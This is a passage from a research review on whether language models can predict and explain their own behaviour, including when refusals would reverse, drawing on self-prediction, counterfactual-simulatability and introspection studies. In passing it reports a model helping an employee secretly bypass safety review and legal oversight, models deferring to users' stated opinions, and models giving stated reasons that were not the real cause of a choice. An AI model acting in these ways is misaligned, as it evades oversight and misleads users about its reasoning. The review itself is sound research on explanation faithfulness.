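| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

Qwen's 25-point lead in naming the letter is far larger than the standard errors, which are a little over 1 point. Qwen was also much better at predicting whether the answer would change. The untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It was nearly always right about the letter when the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% of cases when it did.

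These figures are for Qwen as the target. Li and colleagues also ran the test with Llama as the target and concluded that the advantage holds across the kinds of explanation they studied.

A model can predict how Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. If Qwen does this, it gets the right prediction even when its answer to the question is wrong. Llama gets its own answer, so it has to use examples to learn where Qwen's answers differ. Self-prediction may therefore work unusually well for exam hints. For refusals, the equivalent would be for a model to ignore the apprentice's badge and work out how it would respond to the request alone.

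The researchers found smaller advantages in two tests of a model's internal workings. In one, Qwen and Llama each predicted how replacing some of Qwen's internal values would change Qwen's output. Qwen got both parts of the prediction right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. In the other, models learned to describe what triggers a given pattern of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions and Qwen scored 70.3, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. A closely related model could thus describe the target as well as the target could describe itself, so "privileged" access may not be exclusive to the target.

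The two studies define "itself" differently. Li and colleagues scored every forecast against the original Qwen, so the "self" making the forecasts is a trained copy of the target. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Binder and colleagues instead scored M1's predictions against M1's own behaviour after training.

### Finding edits that change real conversations

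Experiments with exam hints test one kind of change to one kind of prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a wider range, so they built CHIVE, a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it.

- *Sampling.* The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% come from transcripts with system prompts or tools.
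- *Screening.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
- *Investigation.* An agent based on Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the behaviour again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the rates are comparable. A thorough investigation tries 10 to 15 edits.
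- *Verification.* A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 for the test set.

A forecaster assesses up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true or false according to the limits of 50 and 15 points described earlier. The false claims are plausible, because the agent thought each of those edits worth trying. A separate model describes each edit without knowing its result, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

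The researchers then remove claims with vague causes, edits whose effects don't reproduce, and edits that change several things at once. They also balance the set so that about half the claims are true. For Qwen3-8B, this leaves 1,497 of 4,041 claims. A user who asks what would reverse a refusal doesn't have the benefit of this filtering and balancing, and most of the changes they could suggest may do nothing.

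The training data have 10 responses per prompt instead of 30, which takes less compute but makes the measured rates noisier. When a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 22 points. The thresholds still prevent most edits with no effect from being labelled as having a large one, but some edits with moderate effects will get the wrong label.

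The pipeline also finds cases where the model's stated reason is wrong. In one, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, with the written reason that the show "was a big hit". But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In the published example closest to a refusal reversal, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Karvonen and colleagues don't score claims about refusals separately. Such claims may be rare, because the screening step selects for unexpected behaviour and models are expected to refuse obviously harmful requests. More may come from PETRI, the researchers' second source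 of prompts, in which one model leads another through scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. The data are public, so anyone could pick out the claims whose yes-or-no question is about whether the model declined.

### What training on these edits achieves

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to assess claims about their own behaviour, using 36,824 claims for the first and 40,368 for the second. Each model saw the conversation, including its own response, and answered yes or no in a follow-up turn. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and assessed the same claims without training on the target model.

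The main score is the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. On claims from new WildChat investigations, training brought both models from well below Opus to about its level. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.001 below Opus (95% interval −0.021 to +0.020), and the larger model scored 0.013 above it (−0.009 to +0.035). Both also improved on the PETRI conversations, which were unlike their training data.

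This is a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter model. But Opus reached the same level from the conversation alone, with no examples of Qwen's behaviour and no access to its internal workings.

The trained models did slightly better than Opus when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out. Most of this lead came from claims with vague causes, where the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. The lead could reflect self-knowledge, or patterns in Qwen's behavior that any model could learn from tens of thousands of examples.

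The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to hints, which the training data did not include. In one set, users gave their own opinion when asking whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. In the other, exam questions contained cues such as a professor's stated answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the published true and false positive rates, with equal numbers of cases in which the hint did and did not matter.

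| Target | Forecaster | Reddit verdicts | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself, untrained | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, trained | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, untrained | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, trained | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 65% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, while the larger one almost never did. Much of this is a bias toward one answer, which training didn't fully correct. The trained Qwen3.5-397B recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict on a Reddit post, though its AUROC was better than its accuracy suggests.

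Only the small model's Reddit forecasts were clearly more accurate than Opus's. Opus had an advantage on the exam questions because a strong model can often recognise a correct answer, and correct answers were more likely to stay the same.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write explanations of their behaviour, along with the experiments that support them. When the larger model was asked why it had chosen an answer, its explanation was right about whether the hint was responsible in 68% of cases, up from 59% before training and slightly above Opus's 64%. The smaller model did not improve. After training, its explanations attributed its Reddit verdicts to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 82% of those where it didn't.

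### Giving the outsider a view of the network

An outsider that reads only the conversation can't see what happens inside the target. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether seeing inside would help, using three tools that interpret a network's activations (the intermediate values it computes). One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them into labelled features.

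None of the tools helped. When Opus 4.8 assessed claims about Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that writes descriptions.

The tools' outputs often mention both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connect them. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in three of 479 cases where an edit changed Gemma's behaviour. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, after copying the name from a default setting in another tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

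This weakens the case that current tools can readily get better forecasts from a model's activations. The target model might still use information in its activations that the tools can't extract, and comparing self-trained models with outside models tests for that more directly.

### No self-advantage on edited conversations

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. The training was otherwise identical. They tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

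The model that trained on itself did not beat the outsider in either direction. All four trained models came close to Opus or matched it. A small advantage could have gone undetected, since the 95% interval for comparing Qwen with Opus on the same claims was about ±0.02. An advantage comparable to Qwen's lead on exam hints would almost certainly have been detectable.

The researchers also trained Qwen with a penalty, like the one Guo and colleagues used, to keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original. If Qwen's forecasts were based on its own current behaviour, this should have improved them, because the labels would have stayed accurate. The forecasts did not improve, which Karvonen and colleagues consider unsurprising in a model that shows no privileged access.

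The comparison covers only the filtered claims, so it leaves out many of the vague claims on which trained models did better than Opus, where a self-advantage could be largest.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main results can be set side by side:

| | Binder and colleagues, main test | Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Li and colleagues, hints | Karvonen and colleagues, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
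| Forecast | a detail of the reply | whether a follow-up changes the answer | whether the answer changes without a hint, and to what | whether an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs |
| Models | Llama 70B, GPT-4o and others | Llama 70B, GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Length of reply | mostly short | one letter | one letter | up to 500 tokens |
| Training data | six kinds of short task | answers that users challenge | exam questions with a hint | edits to varied conversations |
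| Forecaster sees the target's reply | no | yes | no | yes |
| Self-advantage | about 15 points | none | 25 points for Qwen | none |

The choice of models explains little of the difference in results. Karvonen and colleagues report using the same pair of models as Li and colleagues but got the opposite result. Binder and colleagues, using a single pair, found a large advantage in some cases and none in others.

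Longer replies probably make self-prediction harder, as the film reviews suggest. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage of self-prediction also disappeared in the "Are you sure?" test, where the answers were single letters.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that privileged access may be fragile and appear only under some conditions. This is possible, but it leaves those conditions unspecified. The second is that varied conversations may require more training data, because both models would have to learn the target's general habits before the target could start to use information about itself.

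Evidence from other tasks does not favour this second idea. When Li and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen to describe Llama's internal features, Llama's advantage was largest with little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35%. But describing internal features is very different from making forecasts about conversations, so more training might still reveal an advantage in forecasting.

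The results may also differ because only some forecasters saw the target's reply, an explanation none of the three papers proposes. In the table, a self-advantage appeared only when forecasters did not see the reply. The reply gives the outsider one of the two answers being compared. It may also make the task harder for the target, which may struggle to work out a different answer after reading its own hinted one. Four results are too few to establish this, and the tests differ in other ways.

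The filters in CHIVE may also favour the other model over the one predicting itself. They remove behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Karvonen and colleagues had good reason to do this, since nobody could be expected to explain such changes. But in *Looking Inward*, models predicted this sort of arbitrary detail about themselves better than other models did. The remaining behaviour has causes that a reader can put into words, and another model can understand those causes too.

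Both ideas are easy to test. Researchers could rerun the hint experiment with Qwen's answer included in the question, and rerun the conversation experiment without the target's response. They could also run the self-trained and cross-trained models on all 4,041 unfiltered claims about Qwen.

### What this leaves open for refusals

Gondil did not compare models' predictions about their own refusals with those of an outside forecaster. It is therefore still unknown whether a model has a clear advantage in predicting its own refusals, as it does with second letters, or no advantage, as with answers to "Are you sure?"

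The overlap between models' refusals gives some idea of how well one model could predict another's refusals without training. *FalseReject* (2025) compares the refusals of seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused. These figures imply that both models refused about 56% of the prompts that at least one of them refused.

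If GPT-4.5 had predicted that Claude would refuse exactly the requests GPT-4.5 itself refused, it would have caught about three-quarters of Claude's refusals, and about a third of its predicted refusals would have been wrong. A model could therefore still predict its own refusals better than another model can. But much of the difference between the two models' refusals may come from company policies, which another model could learn from a few thousand examples, so measuring the overlap can't replace a test that gives both models matched training.

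Such a test should run both with and without the target's reply, because a refusal often includes its own explanation. If the target refuses the lock request on the grounds that the lock's owner is unknown, an outside model that sees the reply could predict from the stated reason alone that proof of ownership might reverse the refusal. Without the reply, it would need information about which requests this particular model accepts and refuses.

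The test would also need a larger number of difficult cases than existing refusal data contain. If the self-trained model and the outsider disagree on 20% of the forecasts, and the self-trained model is 5 percentage points more accurate, the test would need about 320 independent forecasts for that lead to reach two standard errors. The requests with mixed outcomes in Gondil's experiment supplied only about 100 for each Claude model.

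## Whether a model's explanation helps others predict it

A model's reason for refusing a request implies which changes to the request should matter. Researchers can test the reason by asking an observer to predict the model's response to a changed request, first without the explanation and then with it. If the second prediction is better, the observer has learned something from the explanation about how the model decides. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

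If a model declines the lock request "because the purpose was unclear", the reason has these implications for the four variants:

| Change to the lock request | What the reason implies |
|---|---|
| the asker is locked out of their own flat | the model should help |
| the user is an apprentice locksmith | the model should probably help, since the job suggests a purpose |
| the asker uses other words | the model should refuse again |
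| the asker wants only the general principle | nothing either way |

An observer who had seen only "I can't help with that" might guess the first three rows from common sense. The model's stated reason helps only if it improves on those guesses. To measure the improvement, the experimenter would have to remove the reason from the refusal the observer sees before making the first prediction.

### Precision without a baseline

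*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this older idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it wrote that pork belly is not hard to find.

The researchers had models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and observers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these implied answers that the model then gave:

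$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x') = o(x')\,],$$

where $C^*$ contains the follow-ups for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the implied answer and $o(x')$ is the actual one. The fourth row of the table above would drop out. If the model helped the tenant and the apprentice but also answered the reworded question, the precision would be two out of three.

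A second measure, generality, is how varied those follow-ups are. The explanation "I don't help with locks" covers more requests than "the purpose was unclear". Generality was not correlated with precision.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. The content of an explanation did matter, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when models were made to argue for the answer opposite to the one they had chosen.

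People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (0.012). A refusal can therefore come with a plausible reason that tells the user little about what would change the refusal.

### The gain for 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline. The researchers tested 18 models, from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose between two options and explained its choices, using seven datasets. In six of them, the model judges a fact about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, it chooses which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

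For the six datasets about people, each follow-up was another entry from the same data that differed in at most two features. This avoids the unrealistic cases that a model may invent. Five models served as observers, four of which were also among the 18. They saw the original case, the model's answer and the changed case, and predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

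$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the normalised gain is 34.7%. In other words, the explanations removed about a third of the errors.

Across all models, the gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Very small models did worst, but size made no clear difference among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the reader also helped prediction more than the step-by-step reasoning, which was five times as long. This is useful for refusals because users often see only the explanation.

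However, the average gain doesn't show that observers learned which changes to a request matter. Without explanations, they predicted too often that a model would change its answer. When a model kept its answer, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. This drop alone could account for that observer's whole gain.

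If the models changed their answers on 20% of the follow-ups, the published averages would imply that gpt-oss-20b caught 76% of the real changes without explanations and 62% with them. Explanations would have helped it catch more only if real changes made up more than about 37% of the follow-ups. For the other four observers, the same calculation gives thresholds between 11% and 35%. The researchers reasonably count fewer false alarms as a benefit, but a user who wants to know what would reverse a refusal needs the real changes, and an observer will miss those if it has only learned to expect no change.

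### Misleading explanations and moral decisions

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanation did not always cause the errors.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill the four men inside it instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the car should not actively redirect harm. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

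Explanations helped much less with these dilemmas than with the other decisions. The average normalised gain was 6.0% on Moral Machines, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so its explanations made predictions worse. Gains were also low on questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Refusals often involve a moral judgement too, so these results are probably a better guide to them than the diabetes figure. But the datasets differ in many ways, and the researchers used a different method to pair the dilemmas, so the topic may not be the cause of the low gains.

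Explanations also seldom show that a decision was close. When the researchers sampled Qwen3-32B repeatedly, they estimated that random variation in its answers would limit its normalised gain to 77.8%, well above the 35.6% it reached. They argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would report such uncertainty. The refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, contained no hedges. If a model declines the lock request in 6 of 20 tries, it will probably explain its refusal as firmly as if it had declined every time.

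Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to one of the car dilemmas but still picked an option. It called the scenario a false dilemma and described its choice as arbitrary, made to comply with the required format. A single follow-up answer can't show whether the choice really was arbitrary.

### Is the model's own explanation special?

To find out whether any sensible explanation would do, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and compared the normalised gains:

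| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanation improved predictions of its behavior more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. The differences are larger than chance would produce, but they are small, and the other model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% of the gain in accuracy. For the GPT-5 family, the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, or one prediction in 80.

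*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents this as evidence of privileged access. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the other model explained its own decision, which happened to be the same, and was never asked to explain the first model's.

In one of the printed examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for her age and education. In the follow-up, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

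The explanations are clearly specific to the models that wrote them, but a model could write such an explanation without examining how it reached its answer, because one network with one set of beliefs about employees produces both. In the same way, a manager who believes that new staff are the ones who quit will decide on that basis and mention it when asked, without examining how they reached the decision.

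Style may add to the effect. An explanation full of doubts suggests that a small change to the request could reverse the decision, and an observer would lose that signal if a more decisive model wrote the substitute. Access to hidden reasoning is a less likely cause. The Gemma models had a small lead even though they don't produce such reasoning, and GPT-5.2 had a lead of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off and Sonnet writing the substitutes.

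A fairer test would show the outside model a batch of GPT-5.2's decisions and ask it to explain why GPT-5.2 made the latest one. It would also help to test explanations from a closely related model. If those were as useful for predicting GPT-5.2's decisions as its own explanations, similarity between the models would be enough to explain the advantage of GPT-5.2's own explanations. For the lock request, an outside model should likewise explain why the first model refused, not why it would refuse the request.

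### People gain confidence more than accuracy

The observers so far have mostly been models, but chat assistants are used by people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They took yes-or-no questions from the set that Chen and colleagues used and created seven kinds of follow-up question. Models wrote three kinds freely. The other four each made a specific edit to the original question: adding a relevant fact, replacing a key term, changing a quantifier such as "some" to "all", or contradicting an assumption.

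Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, with 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up:

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Contradicts an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
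| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 14 correct predictions in 700. If the same people judged the same items both times, the gain would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than about 50 predictions changed between the rounds. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing each question a second time. The combination is still worrying, because a user who reads a reason for a refusal may feel much surer about what would change the refusal without predicting it any better.

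The model judges gained far more, about 0.31 in accuracy for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. Without an explanation, the weaker judge answered only 40.5% of the questions with an added fact correctly, which is worse than chance. Judges could apparently decline to guess, and if Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer, part of the gain comes from judges becoming more willing to answer. The model judge also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much a person would gain.

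The choice of follow-ups affects both how accurately people predict the model's answers and how much an explanation appears to help. People did well on follow-ups that changed a quantifier even before they saw an explanation, which left little room to improve. A reworded lock request would probably also be easy to predict, since an observer can predict the same answer again. Follow-ups that contradicted an assumption were much harder, and the explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

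Judging by their comments, the volunteers predicted best when the follow-up involved a criterion that the explanation had stated. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that made no difference to the model. The explanation "The purpose was unclear" should therefore help people predict the model's response to the locked-out tenant, but help little with the request about how pins work in general.

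### Training models to write more predictive reasoning

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used an observer's success at predicting a model's answers as a training signal. In their main setting, they added a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question with two possible answers. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favoured the rewritten version over the original.

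In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered that it wasn't wrong. Its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to fit her view. It still deferred to her, but readers could now tell this from the reasoning.

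The abstract reports a gain of 35 "accuracy points" with such cues. The measure is in fact the geometric mean of two rates:

$$G = \sqrt{H\,(1-F)},$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate in spotting cue-driven answers. On a set of logic problems, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, $G$ goes from 34% to 92%. Like the F1 score for "change", $G$ is zero for an observer who never flags anything. But a 35-point gain in $G$ does not mean that 35% more predictions were right.

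The gain was only about 2 points when a model wrote more general follow-ups, such as the same question about a different substance. The researchers kept only follow-ups where the observer and the tested model disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer could not succeed just by giving its own answer. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. A fifth dataset showed no gain.

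What the models learned with cues didn't carry over to the general follow-ups. It also helped little with cues that argued against an answer, where $G$ rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. Hase and Potts suggest that the cause may be models' known difficulties with negation. This weakness could matter for refusals, because a model often refuses over a detail that counts against helping, though such a detail need not involve negation.

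Qwen3-235B also did somewhat better when the prompt described the test its reasoning would have to pass, though training beat the best prompt by 25 points. A developer could try the same with refusals by telling the model that a reader will use the reason it gives to predict which changes to the request would alter its response.

### What a reason adds to a published policy

None of these four studies includes refusals. Their tasks are factual questions, preferences between two replies, medical and financial predictions, logic and law problems, and moral judgements. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) aimed to test whether the reason given for a refusal predicts whether the refusal will change, but nearly all the reasons given were of the same kind.

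A test with refusals would also need a better-informed baseline, because the observer may already have read the developer's published policy for the model, and much of the explanation in a refusal may repeat it. For example, if the model refuses to help build a bomb and gives the reason that bombs are dangerous, the reason may be true but add nothing to what the observer knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer predicts 70% of responses correctly with neither the policy nor the model's reason, 84% with the policy alone, and 88% with both. The two together give a normalised gain of 60% over knowing nothing, but the reason gives a gain of only 25% over knowing the policy.

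Observers can also learn a lot about what a model is likely to refuse from how often it refuses in general, even before they read any explanation. *PowerBench* (2026) measured refusals by 24 models across four types of request, three of which would shift power from one party to another. Models that refused more of one type tended to refuse more of the others, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88.

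Knowing how cautious a model is in general isn't enough to predict which circumstances will change its response. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often models help users get around rules. Claude Opus 4.6 helped in 2.9% of control cases and in 53.9% of cases where the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. For GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, the figures were 1.0% and 7.0%. The two models looked almost equally strict in the control cases, but illegitimate authority made a much larger difference to Claude's responses than to GPT-5.4's.

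An observer also can't safely use one model's rules to predict what another will refuse. When Mittal asked four models for their own policies, all four gave the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 categories of harm. A model's explanation is most likely to add to the published policy where that policy leaves the decision to the model's judgement, because the explanation can name a fact missing from the request, such as who owns the lock the user wants to open.

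## What accurate self-prediction would and would not show

Suppose a model refuses the lock request, predicts that it would help an apprentice locksmith, and does help when the experimenter sends that variant in a fresh context. The prediction is useful to the apprentice, but it doesn't show how the model made it. The model may know how chat assistants usually behave, or the wording of the request may make the answer obvious. The model may also predict well because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does, or it may work out its own response internally and report it. Researchers disagree about which of these would count as introspection. None of them would establish that the model's stated reason caused the refusal.

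### Knowing how assistants behave

A model that learned from text about chat assistants could predict that "an assistant" would help a locksmith but not a burglar, and offer that as a prediction about itself. Gondil's results are consistent with this explanation, because a rule based only on how harmful a request looked predicted Claude Sonnet 4's refusals about as well as the model itself did.

A model can also make true statements about itself without examining itself. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which it probably learned in training or read in its prompt. A model could likewise have learned to say "I don't help people break into houses."

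More surprising self-descriptions may have a similar origin. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then described their code as insecure. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that the models' original training text may already have linked unsafe code with statements about writing dangerous code. Similarly, a model trained to refuse more often might come to describe itself as a cautious assistant, then predict what such an assistant would do.

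General knowledge about assistants can't explain how a model predicts the ways it differs from them. If one model helps the apprentice and another refuses, any single prediction for both will be wrong about one. But such cases may be a small part of a test. Suppose two models respond differently to 20 of 100 variants. A forecaster that knows only what the models have in common could be right about the other 80 and guess correctly on half of the 20, for 90% accuracy. A test of self-knowledge should therefore report accuracy separately for the variants on which models differ.

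### Similarity between models

Even on those cases, a model might predict its own behavior better than an outsider can because the outsider is too different from it. An identical twin with no access to your mind may still predict your restaurant order better than a stranger can, just by thinking about what they would order. When Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does, the reason could likewise be that GPT-4o is too different from Llama.

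Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins, such as versions of one OLMo model that started training from different random values. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated how much more probable the model found the first:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

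A value of 1.39 means that the model gives the first sentence four times the probability of the second. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. Then they correlated each model's answers with the probabilities of every model, including its own. If models can report their own knowledge of grammar, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

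On the 294 pairs that divided the models at least slightly, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-twin's. The match was about 0.03 higher than with an unrelated model's probabilities, but that difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for how similar the two models' probabilities were. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the models had to choose the more likely next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

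These results are a good reason to include a near-twin in any test of refusal forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that models can't predict their own refusals. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a model, so there was little agreement in which a self-advantage could appear. The models also had no training in predicting themselves, while those in *Looking Inward* had a lot. Song and colleagues suggest that this training and the lack of a control for similarity may explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage, and acknowledge that other models or settings could give a positive result.

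The earlier experiments give mixed evidence for the similarity explanation. An older Llama model described the internal features of a newer one as well as the newer one could, which fits that explanation. But in a test that apparently used exam hints, a fresh copy of Qwen predicted Guo and colleagues' trained model less well than that model predicted itself, which is hard to explain by similarity alone.

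In the near-twin test, if two versions of a model give the same response to 98% of lock requests, the twin can predict the model almost perfectly by predicting itself, so the model can hardly do better. Researchers would have to find the requests on which the twins differ and compare the two models' predictions on those.

### Clues in the request

A forecaster may not need a sophisticated model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had recorded a model's internal activity as it read sentences about everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They sorted the sentences into two groups according to that activity. The model then saw some of the sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which suggested that it could monitor its own activity.

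Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. The probe received only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before the network has processed the sentence. With the same number of examples, it matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B. A predictor could therefore learn to recognise the groups from the sentences alone, without access to the model's activity.

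In another test, the groups still reflected the model's activity but no longer followed an obvious property of the sentences, such as whether someone had behaved badly. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

The researchers found a similar problem when a model's stored knowledge conflicted with a false statement in its prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted cases into three groups by how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the correct answer, and the model had to predict each case's group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Probes given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the misleading text, were right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively.

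The paper did not test refusals, but its method would be easy to apply to them. The probe would train on the embeddings of requests that a model had refused or answered, then predict the model's response to new ones. Words such as "bomb" would help it considerably. To predict reversals, it would take the original request and the changed words as input. If it predicted the effect of the locksmith's badge as well as the model did, the model's accuracy would not be evidence of privileged access.

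Such a result would not prove that the model used the same clues. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from finding information in a network, and the same caution applies to information in a prompt. When a model always picks its most probable next word, the request and the network together determine whether it refuses, so a complex enough classifier could learn to predict every refusal from the request alone. The important measure is therefore how well a simple classifier predicts refusals after training on a limited number of examples.

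### Simulating the response

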